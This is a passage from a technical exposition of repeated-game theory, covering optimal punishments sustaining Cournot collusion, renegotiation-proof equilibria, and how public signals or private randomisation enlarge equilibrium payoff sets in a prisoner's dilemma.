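| H | −15 | 15 | −15 | 15 |

Future payoffs have to outweigh the gains from deviating. At (H, H) each firm gains 15 by deviating, which is why the punishment shared by both firms requires so much patience. At (L, H) the punished firm gains nothing, but its rival gains 8. At (M, H) the punished firm gains only 4 and its rival only 2. By producing M instead of L, the punished firm takes a loss today, but it also reduces what its rival can earn by abandoning H from 15 to 7, which makes the rival more willing to punish it.

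The simplest way to compensate the punished firm is to return to (L, L) immediately after one period of (M, H). The punishment is then worth −4(1−δ) + 10δ = 14δ − 4, which is nonnegative when δ ≥ 2/7. With this value of q, the condition for staying at (L, L) becomes (14δ − 5)(1−δ) ≥ 0. Collusion is therefore possible when δ is at least 5/14, or about 0.357.

When δ is just below 5/14, the firms would still carry out this punishment, but it is too mild to deter deviations from (L, L). At δ = 1/3, the punishment is worth 2/3 to the punished firm, while sustaining collusion requires a punishment worth exactly 0. For the punishment to be worth 0, a firm that gets −4 in the first period must have a continuation payoff of 8. One period of (M, M) followed by (L, L) forever gives this payoff, since 7 × 2/3 + 10 × 1/3 = 8.

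### Collusion from one-third upwards

The firms therefore use a simple profile with (L, L) forever as the intended path and, as each firm's punishment, (M, H) once, (M, M) once, and then (L, L) forever. The value to the punished firm is

q = −4(1−δ) + 7δ(1−δ) + 10δ² = −4 + 11δ + 3δ² = (3δ − 1)(δ + 4),

which is 0 at δ = 1/3 and positive above it. By the one-shot deviation principle, four conditions remain to be checked:

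- **The punished firm at (M, H).** Complying is worth q. Its best deviation is L, which pays 0 today and q from tomorrow, or δq in all. It complies whenever q ≥ 0, so for every δ ≥ 1/3.
- **The rival at (M, H).** The rival gets 5 in the first period where the punished firm gets −4, and the same payoffs afterwards, so complying is worth q + 9(1−δ). Its best deviation is M, worth 7(1−δ) + δq. Complying is better by (1−δ)(q + 2), which is positive.
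- **Both firms at (M, M).** Each is making its best reply, so it gains nothing today by deviating. It would also exchange a continuation payoff of 10 for q, which is less than 10.
- **Both firms at (L, L).** Staying is worth 10 and deviating is worth 15(1−δ) + δq. The difference is (1−δ)(3δ − 1)(δ + 5), which is 0 at δ = 1/3 and positive for every higher δ below 1.

The fourth condition covers both the intended path and the end of the punishment. All the conditions hold whenever δ ≥ 1/3, so the firms can collude at the lowest δ that the security level allows. At δ = 0.4, the punishment is worth 0.88 to the punished firm, which would get about 0.35 by resisting. Its rival gets 6.28 by carrying out the punishment and about 4.55 by refusing. A firm that leaves (L, L) gets about 9.35 instead of 10.

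When δ is below 1/3, no pure-strategy equilibrium includes (L, L), even for a single period. A firm that produces L against L gives up 5 today, and its payoff after a deviation is at least 0, so it needs a continuation payoff of at least 5(1−δ)/δ, which is more than 10 for these values of δ. Both firms would need more than 10, but their payoffs never add up to more than 20. A public signal does not change this, because both firms know after the draw that they are to play (L, L). The argument does not cover private randomisation, because a firm whose rival mixes between L and M gives up less than 5 on average by producing L, since it gives up only 4 against M.

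If δ reflects only interest, Nash reversion (δ ≥ 5/8) supports (L, L) at interest rates up to 60% per period, while the punishment that begins with (M, H) (δ ≥ 1/3) supports it at rates up to 200%.

When δ is above 1/3, this punishment gives the punished firm more than 0 (2.25 at δ = 1/2, for instance). That is harsh enough to sustain (L, L), but it is not always the worst credible punishment. With a public signal, the firms can hold the punished firm to exactly 0 at every δ ≥ 1/3. They play (M, H), then use the signal before the next period to switch to (L, L) with probability 0.4(1−δ)/δ and otherwise repeat (M, H). The probability of switching is 0.8 at δ = 1/3 and 0.4 at δ = 1/2. The punished firm's expected continuation payoff exactly offsets the −4 it gets from (M, H). The rival gets at least 9(1−δ) by carrying out the punishment, against 7(1−δ) if it refuses.

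### Side payments and less patient firms

Kranz (2012), in *Interactively Solving Repeated Games*, uses a computer to solve the same game, but lets the firms pay each other before and after they choose their outputs. The payoffs they can reach with payments are an upper bound on what they can reach without them. Kranz finds that the firms can sustain (L, L) whenever δ is at least 1/3, that the worst payoff for each firm is 0, and that the profile used to punish a firm is again (M, H). Payments therefore do not lower the threshold for full collusion.

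Payments between the firms simplify the calculation. A firm with more than enough reason to comply can pay the other, so only the sum of their gains from deviating matters. At (L, L) that sum is 5 + 5 = 10, and the firms would jointly lose 20 if both fell to their worst payoff. They can therefore sustain (L, L) if 10(1−δ) ≤ 20δ, or δ ≥ 1/3.

For δ between 1/4 and 1/3, Kranz finds that the firms do best by playing (L, M) in every period, for a joint payoff of 18, and sharing the profit through payments. The gains from deviating total 4 at (L, M) and 6 at the punishment profile (M, H), so the punishment determines the minimum δ: 6(1−δ) ≤ 18δ, or δ ≥ 1/4. Below 1/4, each firm gets 7 in every equilibrium. Payments can only enlarge the set of payoffs, so without them the firms cannot sustain anything but (M, M) either, at least in pure strategies.

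Without payments, firms with a δ a little below 1/3 can take turns. Suppose δ = 0.3 and they alternate between (L, M) and (M, L). The firm due to produce L averages about 5.77, and the other averages about 12.23. After a deviation, the punished firm produces M and its rival produces H for one period. They then resume the alternation, with the punished firm producing M first. The punished firm averages about 0.87 if it accepts this and 0.26 if it resists. Its rival gets 5.23 by carrying out the punishment and 5.16 by refusing, so the threat is only just credible. During the alternation, the firm due to produce L would also get 5.16 by deviating, which is less than 5.77.

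The firm that produces L first does worse than the 7 it would earn at (M, M), although the joint payoff is 18 instead of 14. If the firms toss a coin at the start to decide which of them produces L first, each expects 9 before the toss. Nash reversion could not support this arrangement at δ = 0.3, because the firm chosen to produce L first would rather have 7 forever.

### Firms of unequal strength

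When the firms differ, it may be impossible to hold one of them to its security level. In *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring*, Abreu and Sannikov (2014) solve a duopoly with the same three outputs in which firm 1 earns more than firm 2. At (M, M), the one-period equilibrium, firm 1 gets 10 and firm 2 gets 4. The firms see a public signal.

At δ = 0.4, the worst equilibrium payoff is exactly 0 for firm 2 but about 0.43 for firm 1. Both firms could secure 0 by producing L against H. (Abreu and Sannikov give firm 1's security level as 1, but their payoff table implies 0.)

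The worst punishment for firm 1 again starts with firm 1 producing M and firm 2 producing H. Firm 1 gets −1 that day. Firm 2 gets 0 and could get 4 by switching to M, so at δ = 0.4 it will produce H only if its continuation payoff is at least 6. Firm 1's lowest payoff in any equilibrium that gives firm 2 at least 6 is about 2.58. Firm 1's payoff from the whole punishment is then −1 × 0.6 + 2.58 × 0.4, or about 0.43.

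Firm 1 is willing to accept this, since resisting would earn it only about 0.17. The firms could punish firm 1 more harshly if only its incentives mattered, but firm 2 needs a reward for punishing, and that reward also benefits firm 1.

### When players share the same payoffs

Ali presents an extreme case of this problem, taken from Fudenberg and Maskin. Three players each choose between two actions. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1; otherwise each gets 0. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions from each other, so every security level is 0.

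Yet no pure-strategy equilibrium gives anyone less than 1, however patient the players are. With three players and two actions, at least two players always choose the same action, and the third can earn 1 by matching them. Let w be the lowest equilibrium payoff, which is the same for all three because their payoffs are always equal. In the first period of the worst equilibrium, some player can earn 1, and after deviating she gets at least w. So w ≥ (1−δ) + δw, which means w ≥ 1. Ali shows that if the players may randomise, the lowest equilibrium payoff is still at least 1/4. The players get exactly 1/4 if each chooses either action with equal probability in every period.

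Manea notes that the players cannot give a punisher an incentive to hold down a deviator if the two have identical payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem for three or more players therefore assumes that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players, so that the players can reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator. In Ali's version of the proof, the others hold a deviator to her security level for a fixed number of periods. Afterwards each punisher gets slightly more than she would have got after being punished herself, a bonus the deviator does not get. Ray points out that two-player games do not need the assumption. Two players can always hold each other down at the same time, as the firms do at (H, H), whereas no action profile in the three-player game holds everyone down at once.

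## Cournot oligopoly: a short price war, then collusion

With three output levels, one can find the best punishment by trying a few pairs of outputs, but when firms can choose any output, there are infinitely many punishment paths to compare. Abreu (1986), in *Extremal equilibria of oligopolistic supergames*, showed that for identical firms that always act alike, one can find the best punishment by choosing just two outputs, a high one for a single period (the stick) and a low one from then on (the carrot).

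### A duopoly with linear demand

In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities. Suppose two firms produce q₁ and q₂ and sell at the price 1 − q₁ − q₂. Lambertini and Sasaki (1998), in *Optimal Punishments in Linear Duopoly Supergames with Product Differentiation*, measure this price net of the constant unit cost, so costs drop out of the calculation and a negative price means that the firms are selling below cost.

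If both firms produce q, each earns u(q) = q(1−2q). A firm whose rival produces q does best by producing (1−q)/2 and earns d(q) = (1−q)²/4. If the rival produces 1 or more, the firm does best by producing nothing, so its security level is 0.

In the one-period equilibrium each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. Joint profit is highest when the two firms together produce the monopoly output of 1/2. Each then produces 1/4 and earns 1/8. A firm can cheat by producing 3/8, which earns it 9/64, or 1/64 more than its share. Nash reversion deters this if

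1/8 ≥ (1−δ) × 9/64 + δ × 1/9, that is, when δ ≥ 9/17 (about 0.53).

### Why two outputs are enough

Let b be the best payoff and w the worst among equilibria in which all firms produce the same amount after every history, even after one of them has cheated. Outputs have no upper limit, but b and w still exist because no equilibrium includes a loss too large for future profits to make up. Ray gives a short proof that two outputs are enough to produce b and w. The proof assumes that the firms can make their profits as low as they like by raising output together, and that a firm's best-reply profit d never rises when the others produce more. The duopoly satisfies both assumptions.

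The worst equilibrium may spread its low profits over many periods. Its payoff from the second period on is at most b, so replacing those periods with the best equilibrium cannot lower the total payoff. We can then raise first-period output until the total is again w. The new punishment is one period at a high output s, followed by the best equilibrium. Since s is at least as high as the original first-period output, a firm that refuses to produce it earns no more than it could have earned by refusing in the original equilibrium. That was at most w, which the firm still earns by complying, so it does not gain by refusing.

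The best equilibrium can be simplified in a similar way. Its payoff b is a weighted average of profits in different periods, so in at least one period each firm earns b or more. If each earns more, the firms can raise output until each earns exactly b. Suppose they produce this amount, c, in every period. A firm's best deviation is then no more profitable than in the original period. Obeying in that period was worth at most b and was at least as good as deviating, so the firms will also keep to c. The carrot is therefore a constant output with u(c) = b.

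The worst payoff w also equals d(s), the payoff from the best one-period reply to the stick. As with any optimal punishment, w cannot be less than d(s). If w were greater, the firms could raise the stick slightly, so that the punishment was worth a little less than w but still at least d(s). No firm would gain by deviating from the higher stick, and the harsher threat would still deter deviations from the carrot. This would be an equilibrium with a payoff below w, which contradicts the definition of w.

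### Finding the stick and the carrot

A firm that cheats on the carrot faces the stick in the next period, when it would otherwise have had the carrot. A firm that refuses the stick also faces it in the next period instead of the carrot. Both lose the same amount, so the two conditions for an equilibrium have the same right-hand side:

d(c) − u(c) ≤ δ[u(c) − u(s)] and d(s) − u(s) ≤ δ[u(c) − u(s)].

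In the linear duopoly, the gain from deviating when both firms produce q is d(q) − u(q) = (1−3q)²/4, which depends only on how far q is from the Cournot output of 1/3. Each firm's share of the monopoly output, 1/4, is 1/12 below the Cournot output, and the punishment output (the stick) of 5/12 is 1/12 above it, so the gain from deviating is 1/64 in both cases. The punishment lasts one period, during which the price is 1/6, half the Cournot price. Each firm earns 5/72 in that period, which is 1/18 less than its collusive profit of 1/8. Neither firm gains by deviating from collusion or from the punishment if 1/64 ≤ δ/18, or δ ≥ 9/32 (about 0.28).

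When δ is below 9/32, the firms cannot sustain the monopoly output with symmetric punishments, but they can still collude partially. Suppose the carrot is 1/3 − e and the stick 1/3 + e. The gain from either deviation is 9e²/4, and u(c) − u(s) is 2e/3, so the largest possible e is 8δ/27. Nash reversion allows the firms to cut output by only 4δ/(27−3δ), about half as much when δ is small.

When δ is above 9/32, the firms can keep the monopoly output as the carrot and make the stick harsher. At δ = 1/2, the harshest symmetric punishment has each firm produce 1/2, which drives the price to zero for one period. The punishment gives each firm 0 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16, compared with 1/9 under Nash reversion, which cannot sustain the monopoly output at this δ. A firm that refuses to produce 1/2 also gets 1/16, because its best reply is to produce 1/4 and sell it at a price of 1/4.

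| δ | Carrot (output per firm) | Stick (output per firm) | Price during the stick | Value of the punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.304 | 0.363 | 0.274 | 0.101 |
| 9/32 | 0.25 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.085 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.782 | −0.563 | 0.012 |
| 8/9 | 0.25 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

More patient firms accept a bigger loss in the first period. At δ = 8/9 each firm loses 1 then, and the punishment is worth exactly 0. At this δ or higher, no credible punishment of any kind can be harsher.

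The thresholds depend on how similar the two products are. Lambertini and Sasaki give the general formula (2+γ)²/[16(1+γ)], where γ measures how much one firm's output reduces the price of the other's product. For identical products, γ is 1 and the threshold is 9/32. The threshold falls toward 1/4 as γ approaches 0 and the products hardly compete.

### Why unequal punishments can be harsher

For δ below 8/9, the harshest symmetric punishment leaves each firm with more than its security level. In that case, according to *A note on Abreu (1986)*, a harsher asymmetric punishment exists. Lambertini and Sasaki write that no punishment can sustain full collusion below their threshold, but this is true only of symmetric punishments. At δ = 0.27, for instance, the following punishment sustains the monopoly output:

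| Period of the punishment | Punished firm's output | Rival's output | Punished firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.404 | 0.425 | 0.0691 | 0.0727 |
| Second | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.1176 | 0.1323 |
| Every later period | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1250 | 0.1250 |

This punishment is worth 0.0827 to the punished firm. Deterring cheating on the monopoly output requires a value of no more than about 0.08275, so the punishment is just harsh enough, while the harshest symmetric punishment at this δ, worth 0.0860, is too mild. Every condition holds, though the margins are narrow. In the first period, the punished firm gets 0.08272 by complying and 0.08267 by refusing, and its rival gets 0.0882 by complying and 0.0872 by refusing. In the second period, the punished firm gets 0.11960 by complying and 0.11959 by deviating.

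The rival is willing to produce more than the symmetric stick of 0.413 because it gets the larger share of the market in the second period. This leaves a smaller share for the punished firm, which makes the punishment harsher still.

The same feature makes asymmetric punishments hard to characterise. When the firms always act alike, b is the only best reward after the stick. When they can act differently, many divisions of profit may follow the stick, and one that gives the punisher more may give the punished firm too little to make it comply. Which divisions the firms can sustain also depends on the punishments available. Abreu found that an asymmetric optimal punishment also starts with a stick, followed by an equilibrium path such that no other equilibrium path makes both firms better off. No pair of equations like the one for symmetric firms describes these paths, which can change from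 period to period in complicated ways. The firm that earns less at one stage may earn more at another.

### When losses are limited

Abreu's result depends on firms being able to incur losses as large as they like. He assumes a positive unit cost and a price that approaches zero as output grows, so a firm can always lose more by selling more below cost. Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel (2009), in *Optimal Collusion with Limited Severity Constraint*, point out that most later applications drop this assumption, for example by limiting firms' capacity or by assuming that buyers want only a finite quantity even at a price of zero. A price floor set by a regulator, or investors who will not tolerate heavy losses, would also limit the severity of the punishment.

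Suppose neither firm in the linear duopoly can produce more than 3/8. This cap rules out the stick of 5/12 but leaves the gain from cheating at 1/64, because the most profitable deviation is to produce 3/8. With a stick of 3/8, each firm earns 3/32, which is 1/32 less than its collusive profit. A one-period punishment therefore sustains the monopoly output only if 1/64 ≤ δ/32, or δ ≥ 1/2.

A longer price war helps, up to a point. A firm whose rival produces at full capacity can still earn d(3/8) = 25/256, which is now its security level. Even with the harshest threat, full collusion therefore requires

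1/8 ≥ (1−δ) × 9/64 + δ × 25/256, that is, when δ ≥ 4/11 (about 0.36).

At δ = 4/11, the firms reach this limit by producing 3/8 for two periods and about 0.287 for a third, then returning to 1/4. This threshold is lower than the 1/2 for a one-period war but higher than the 9/32 that applies without a capacity limit.

Billette de Villemeur and colleagues prove this more generally for symmetric punishments. Extending the punishment beyond one period lowers the δ that collusion requires when a limit on losses binds, but not when losses are unlimited. With a binding limit, a finite number of periods is always enough to get the full benefit. But because firms discount later periods, a longer punishment usually cannot make up completely for a milder first period.

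A short price war followed by collusion can work as a punishment in some cases where a firm would earn nothing by refusing to take part. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application* studies price wars of this kind. Suppose the market price is 1 − Q, or zero if total output Q exceeds 1, and each unit costs 0.1 to produce. If both firms produce 1, neither can raise the price above zero by changing its own output. Each loses 0.1 per period, and a firm that refuses to take part can do no better than stop producing and earn 0.

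At δ = 0.9, the firms can sustain this price war for at most six periods before they return to collusion. The punishment is then worth about 0.007 to each firm. A seventh period would make its value negative, and the firms would refuse to take part. To bring the value down to 0 with a single period of war, each firm would have to produce about 9.1 units, about forty times its collusive output of 0.225.

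If production were free in this model, the firms would lose only forgone profit in a war with outputs of 1. A firm would earn 0 whether it complied or refused, so it would have no reason to refuse. One period of this war would sustain the monopoly output whenever δ ≥ 1/8. The figures of 5/12 and 9/32 therefore depend on treating the price as net of a cost, so that it can become negative.

In the same way, high costs can make collusion easier, because a price of zero then causes larger losses. George Symeonidis found more collusion in capital-intensive industries and attributed it to barriers to entry. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues suggest that these larger losses are one reason for his finding. They also cite a study by Gagné and colleagues of Quebec's minimum petrol price. After the government introduced the minimum, price wars became milder but lasted longer, and average margins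 hardly changed.

When products are complements, producing more of one raises the price of the other, so firms punish by producing less rather than more. Output cannot fall below zero, which limits how severe the punishment can be. Lambertini and Sasaki find that for strong complements (γ below −2/3) no one-period punishment can sustain full collusion. The firms would have to punish for longer or settle for less than the monopoly profit.

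### Would the firms go through with the price war?

At δ = 1/2, each firm expects 1/16 from the price war after one of them cheats, but would get 1/8 if both ignored the cheating and went on colluding. Subgame perfection allows the price war because it only requires that no firm wants to back out alone. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that firms that can talk to each other would back out together. But if the firms expect to do that, either one can cheat, take its extra 1/64, and go back to colluding without being punished.

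An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both players would exchange for another situation in the same equilibrium. Stick-and-carrot punishments fail this test, as does any other symmetric punishment. Firms that always act alike have equal payoffs, so a situation that is worse for one is worse for both. To pass the test, payoffs would have to be the same after every history. That leaves no way to punish, so only the one-period equilibrium survives.

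Collusion survives if the punishment benefits the punisher. In the linear duopoly, suppose a firm that cheats must produce nothing for one period while its rival produces the whole monopoly output of 1/2. Both then go back to producing 1/4 each. The rival earns 1/4 in that period, twice its usual profit, so it has no reason to skip the punishment. The cheat's average discounted payoff from the start of the punishment is δ/8. If it produced 1/4 during the punishment instead, it would earn 1/16 in that period, but the punishment would restart. It therefore complies if δ/8 ≥ 1/16, or δ ≥ 1/2. The threat of punishment also deters cheating at these values of δ.

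At δ = 1/2 this punishment gives the cheat 1/16, the same as the price war, but it gives the rival 3/16 instead of 1/16. The firms together earn the monopoly profit in every period, so no new agreement could make both better off. However, the firms need more patience than with the stick of 5/12, which works whenever δ is at least 9/32.

For very patient firms, the requirement mainly limits how unequally they can share the profit. Farrell and Maskin show that in the linear Cournot duopoly each firm must get more than one-ninth of the monopoly profit. If the punishments also must not waste any profit, each must get more than a quarter. When firms compete in prices, each must get almost a third. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions suit three or more players, because a smaller group might then renegotiate without the others.

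Other theorists have questioned whether players would renegotiate so freely. Farrell and Maskin describe a proposal by David Pearce, who points out that a new agreement would need punishments too. Players might reasonably accept a harsh punishment if every alternative agreement would sometimes leave them just as badly off. Under his proposal, the loss from renegotiation disappears as δ approaches 1.

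*Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1993) develops the idea for players with equal bargaining power. A player can object to a low payoff only if some other self-enforcing agreement never gives anyone so little. Under modest assumptions, this leads back to equilibria in which the players always act alike.

The harshest price war is still open to objection, however. At δ = 1/2 this punishment is worth 1/16 to a firm, which could point out that repeating the Cournot output never gives anyone less than 1/9. At this δ, the symmetric agreement with the highest worst payoff has each firm produce 5/17 (about 0.294) and earn about 0.121. Its punishment is a single period at about 0.324 per firm, and is worth about 0.118. This output is still below the Cournot output of 1/3, so the firms punish by colluding a little less.

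Peter DeMarzo and Geir Asheim defend harsh punishments differently. In their theories, which Farrell and Maskin also survey, the original plan serves as a social norm that any player can insist on returning to at any time. In Asheim's version, this can make skipping a punishment dangerous. Suppose two firms agree to forget an offence, and one of them then cheats and demands a return to the norm. Under the norm, both firms deviated when they failed to carry out the punishment, and joint deviations go unpunished, so the new cheat escapes. A firm that foresees this has a reason to refuse the offer to forget.

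All these theories define which agreements would survive renegotiation without modelling the talks. Miller and Watson later included the negotiation in the game, along with what the players do if they fail to agree. In their model, how well the players can do depends critically on their relative bargaining power.

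## A prisoner's dilemma in which the signal fills the gaps between equilibria

In the duopolies, most of the work went into finding a harsh enough punishment. The prisoner's dilemma needs no such search, because permanent defection is an optimal penal code at every δ. Even with this threat, the players may be unable to reach most of the payoffs that both prefer to permanent defection. Prokopovych and Smith (2003), in *Subgame Perfect Correlated Equilibria in Repeated Games*, study the following game at δ = 1/2:

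| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1: D** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Playing C lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other does. Each player's security level is 0. The feasible payoffs that give both players at least 0 fill the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (3/2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3/2). Every equilibrium payoff lies in this quadrilateral, which has area 3/2.

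A player who defects when she should cooperate gains 1 today and gets 0 from tomorrow on. She cooperates only if δw ≥ 1 − δ, where w is her continuation payoff from obeying. At δ = 1/2, w must be at least 1. At any lower δ, w would have to exceed 1, and permanent defection is then the only equilibrium, with or without a signal.

### The payoffs that pure strategies reach

Suppose first that the players use pure strategies and have no signal. If both cooperate today, each needs a continuation payoff of at least 1. Their payoffs never add up to more than 2, so the continuation payoffs must be (1, 1), which requires (C, C) in every later period.

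If player 2 cooperates alone, only she needs a continuation payoff of at least 1. The players cannot both defect tomorrow, because she would then need 2 from the day after, and no equilibrium gives her more than 3/2. If she cooperated alone again, she would need even more. So the players must either switch to (C, C) forever or let player 2 defect tomorrow while player 1 cooperates. In the second case, player 1 becomes the lone cooperator, and the players face the same two options with the roles reversed.

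The players can therefore take turns at defecting for as long as they like and then cooperate forever. If player 1 defects first, the payoffs are:

| Rounds of taking turns before (C, C) forever | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 9/8 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 33/32 | 0 |
| No end | 1 | 0 |

These are all the equilibrium payoffs that give player 1 at least 1. The mirror images, with player 2 defecting first, are all those that give player 2 at least 1. Any equilibrium that gives both players less than 1 must start with mutual defection, which yields 0 today, so each player's payoff is half the continuation payoff. One round of mutual defection turns (1, 1) into (1/2, 1/2) and (3/2, 0) into (3/4, 0), and each further round halves them again. Permanent defection adds (0, 0), which completes the list.

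Every equilibrium path thus consists of some rounds of mutual defection, then some rounds of taking turns, then mutual cooperation forever. The players can skip any of these phases or stay in one for good. There are only countably many such paths, so the payoffs are isolated points that accumulate at a few limits, and together they have zero area. Of the million or so possible histories of ten periods, only 121 are the beginning of an equilibrium path.

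The gaps arise from the players' incentives. At δ = 1/2 the periods have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, like the digits of a binary fraction, so the players could produce any feasible payoffs exactly by choosing when each of them cooperates. To get 3/4 each, for example, they could cooperate once, defect once, and then cooperate forever. But after the first period this path is worth only 1/2 to each of them, less than the 1 that cooperation requires. A player who defected at the start would get 1 instead of 3/4. No equilibrium in pure strategies gives both players the same payoff between 1/2 and 1.

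### What private randomisation adds

Players who can randomise privately can reach far more equilibrium payoffs. Sorin (1986), in *On Repeated Games with Complete Information*, found the exact set of these payoffs for a similar prisoner's dilemma at the lowest δ that allows any cooperation. Prokopovych and Smith carry his result over to this game, where the lowest such δ is 1/2.

The players need to randomise only in the first period. What they do afterwards depends on the actions they see. After (C, C) they cooperate forever, and after (D, D) they defect forever. If exactly one of them cooperated, they take turns forever, and the one who cooperated defects first, which gives her 1 from then on and the other player 0. Adding these continuation payoffs to the first period's payoffs, each with a weight of 1/2, gives the following totals:

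| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: D** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each player's total is now 1 if the other cooperates and 0 if the other defects, whatever she does herself, so she is willing to randomise with any probabilities. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, their expected payoffs are q and p respectively, so the players can reach every point of the unit square. For example, they get payoffs of 0.3 and 0.8 if player 1 cooperates with probability 0.8 and player 2 with probability 0.3.

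The players can also reach two line segments outside the square. To reach the first, player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, and the players then continue with a point in the square that gives player 2 a payoff of 1. Player 2 gets 0 overall, while player 1 gets anything from 1 to 3/2, depending on the point. Swapping the players' roles gives the other segment.

No other equilibrium payoffs are possible. Suppose an equilibrium gave player 1 a payoff of 1 + x and player 2 a payoff of y, with x and y both positive. If the players use pure actions today, player 1 must defect while player 2 cooperates, and the continuation payoffs must be 2x for player 1 and 1 + 2y for player 2. These payoffs have the same form as the original pair, with the players' roles exchanged and x and y doubled. Supporting them would require doubling x and y again, and repeated doubling soon takes the payoffs outside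 the feasible set.

When the players randomise today, x and y need not both double, so Sorin tracks their product xy instead. Some continuation payoff must be of the same kind and have a product at least twice as large in this game, or at least four times as large in Sorin's game.

The unit square has an area of 1, so private randomisation fills two-thirds of the region. The missing third is two triangles in which one player gets more than 1 and the other more than 0. They include every efficient payoff pair except (1, 1) and the two extremes.

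Other payoffs can produce the same shape. Berg and Schoenmakers (2017), in *Construction of Subgame-Perfect Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in Repeated Games*, use a dilemma that pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. At δ = 1/3, the equilibrium payoffs are the square from (1, 1) to (3, 3) and two segments that extend it to 11/3.

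### What one coin toss adds

A public signal makes every payoff in the two triangles an equilibrium payoff. The four corners of the region, (0, 0), (3/2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3/2), are pure-strategy equilibrium payoffs even without the signal. Every other point in the region is a weighted average of these corners, so a single public draw before the first period can achieve it by selecting among the four equilibria with the weights as probabilities. After the draw, the players follow an ordinary equilibrium, so neither gains by deviating.

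Prokopovych and Smith give the example of (1/2, 5/4), halfway between (1, 1) and (0, 3/2). The players toss a fair coin. After heads they cooperate forever. After tails player 2 defects once while player 1 cooperates, and then both cooperate forever. After heads player 1 expects 1, and she could also get 1 by defecting at once. After tails she expects 0, since she gets −1 today and 1 from tomorrow on, and she would also get 0 by defecting. She is indifferent in both cases, so she has no reason to disobey.

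The coin must be public, even though it affects only what player 2 does in the first period. If she tossed it privately, player 1 would not know which side came up. She would then defect even after heads if play continued with mutual cooperation either way, because she would get 3/2 by defecting today and 1 by cooperating. With a public coin, player 1 can tell when she defects after heads. Permanent defection then follows, and she gets only 1, no more than by cooperating.

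Changing the later payoffs to make player 2 indifferent does not help either. A payoff on the line between (1, 1) and (0, 3/2) requires player 1 to cooperate in every period, and player 2's continuation payoff is then always between 1 and 3/2. She therefore gets at least 3/2 by defecting today and at most 5/4 by cooperating, so she is never willing to randomise.

A fixed path with the same average payoffs would not be an equilibrium. Suppose the players cooperate in the first period, player 2 alone defects in the second, and both cooperate from then on. This path is worth 1/2 to player 1 and 5/4 to player 2. But player 1's continuation payoff after the first period is 0, so she would get 1 by defecting in that period instead of 1/2 by cooperating. The path and the coin both give each equilibrium's payoffs a weight of one half. On the path, however, player 1 faces the bad equilibrium after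 she has cooperated, which removes her reason to cooperate. The coin is tossed before the first period, so she is either in the bad equilibrium from the start or never in it.

| What the players can use | Equilibrium payoffs at δ = 1/2 | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Pure strategies | Countably many points | 0 |
| Private randomisation | The unit square and two segments | 1 |
| Pure strategies and a public signal | Every feasible payoff that gives both at least 0 | 3/2 |

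Private recommendations from a mediator, which Prokopovych and Smith also study, give a set between the last two.

### Why gaps make patience unreliable

A public signal lets the players average any two equilibria, so the set of equilibrium payoffs is convex (it contains every point on the line between any two of its members). This is why more patience never removes an equilibrium payoff. Suppose that at some δ the players produce v from today's payoffs u and continuation payoffs w, so that v = (1−δ)u + δw. At a higher δ, today counts for less, and the continuation payoffs needed to produce v lie on the line between w and v. Since w and v are both equilibrium payoffs, convexity makes these equilibrium payoffs too. Deviating does not become more attractive, because the deviator's gain today counts for less and her later punishment counts for more.

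Without a signal, the required continuation payoffs may lie in a gap between equilibrium payoffs. At δ = 1/2, the players produce (3/2, 0) by letting player 1 defect once and then cooperating forever. At δ = 0.6, the same first period would require continuation payoffs of (7/6, 2/3). No equilibrium without a signal gives these payoffs, which lie a third of the way from (1, 1) to (3/2, 0). With a signal, the players draw a new one after the first period and either cooperate forever, with probability 2/3, or start over.

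Mailath, Obara and Sekiguchi (2000), in *The Maximum Efficient Equilibrium Payoff in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, study how player 1's best efficient payoff in this same game changes with δ when there is no signal. A payoff is efficient if no feasible alternative makes one player better off without hurting the other. Player 1's best efficient payoff is 3/2 at δ = 1/2. Just above δ = 1/2, it is 2 − δ, which falls as δ rises. Player 1's best efficient outcome is still one period of (D, C) followed by mutual cooperation, but more patient players give less weight to that first period. Player 1 gets at most 1.4 at δ = 0.6 and at most 1.3 at δ = 0.7.

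When δ reaches 1/√2 (about 0.707), player 2 becomes willing to cooperate alone twice in a row, and player 1's best payoff jumps back to 3/2. Between there and δ = 3/4, player 1 can get 3/2 at uncountably many values of δ, but arbitrarily close to each of them are others at which she cannot. When she can't, her best path eventually repeats a cycle of (C, C) and (D, C). Private randomisation does not help with efficient payoffs in this range.

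When δ is at least 3/4, the players can use pure strategies alone to reach every efficient payoff that gives both of them at least 0. The efficient payoffs that favour player 1 give player 2 between 0 and 1. If play starts with (D, C), the players can at best reach those that give her up to 2δ − 1, and if it starts with (C, C), those that give her at least 2 − 2δ. These ranges meet at δ = 3/4, but at δ = 0.6 they leave out everything between 0.2 and 0.8. With a signal, the players can reach all these payoffs when δ is at least 1/2.

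### Payoff sets that look like fractals

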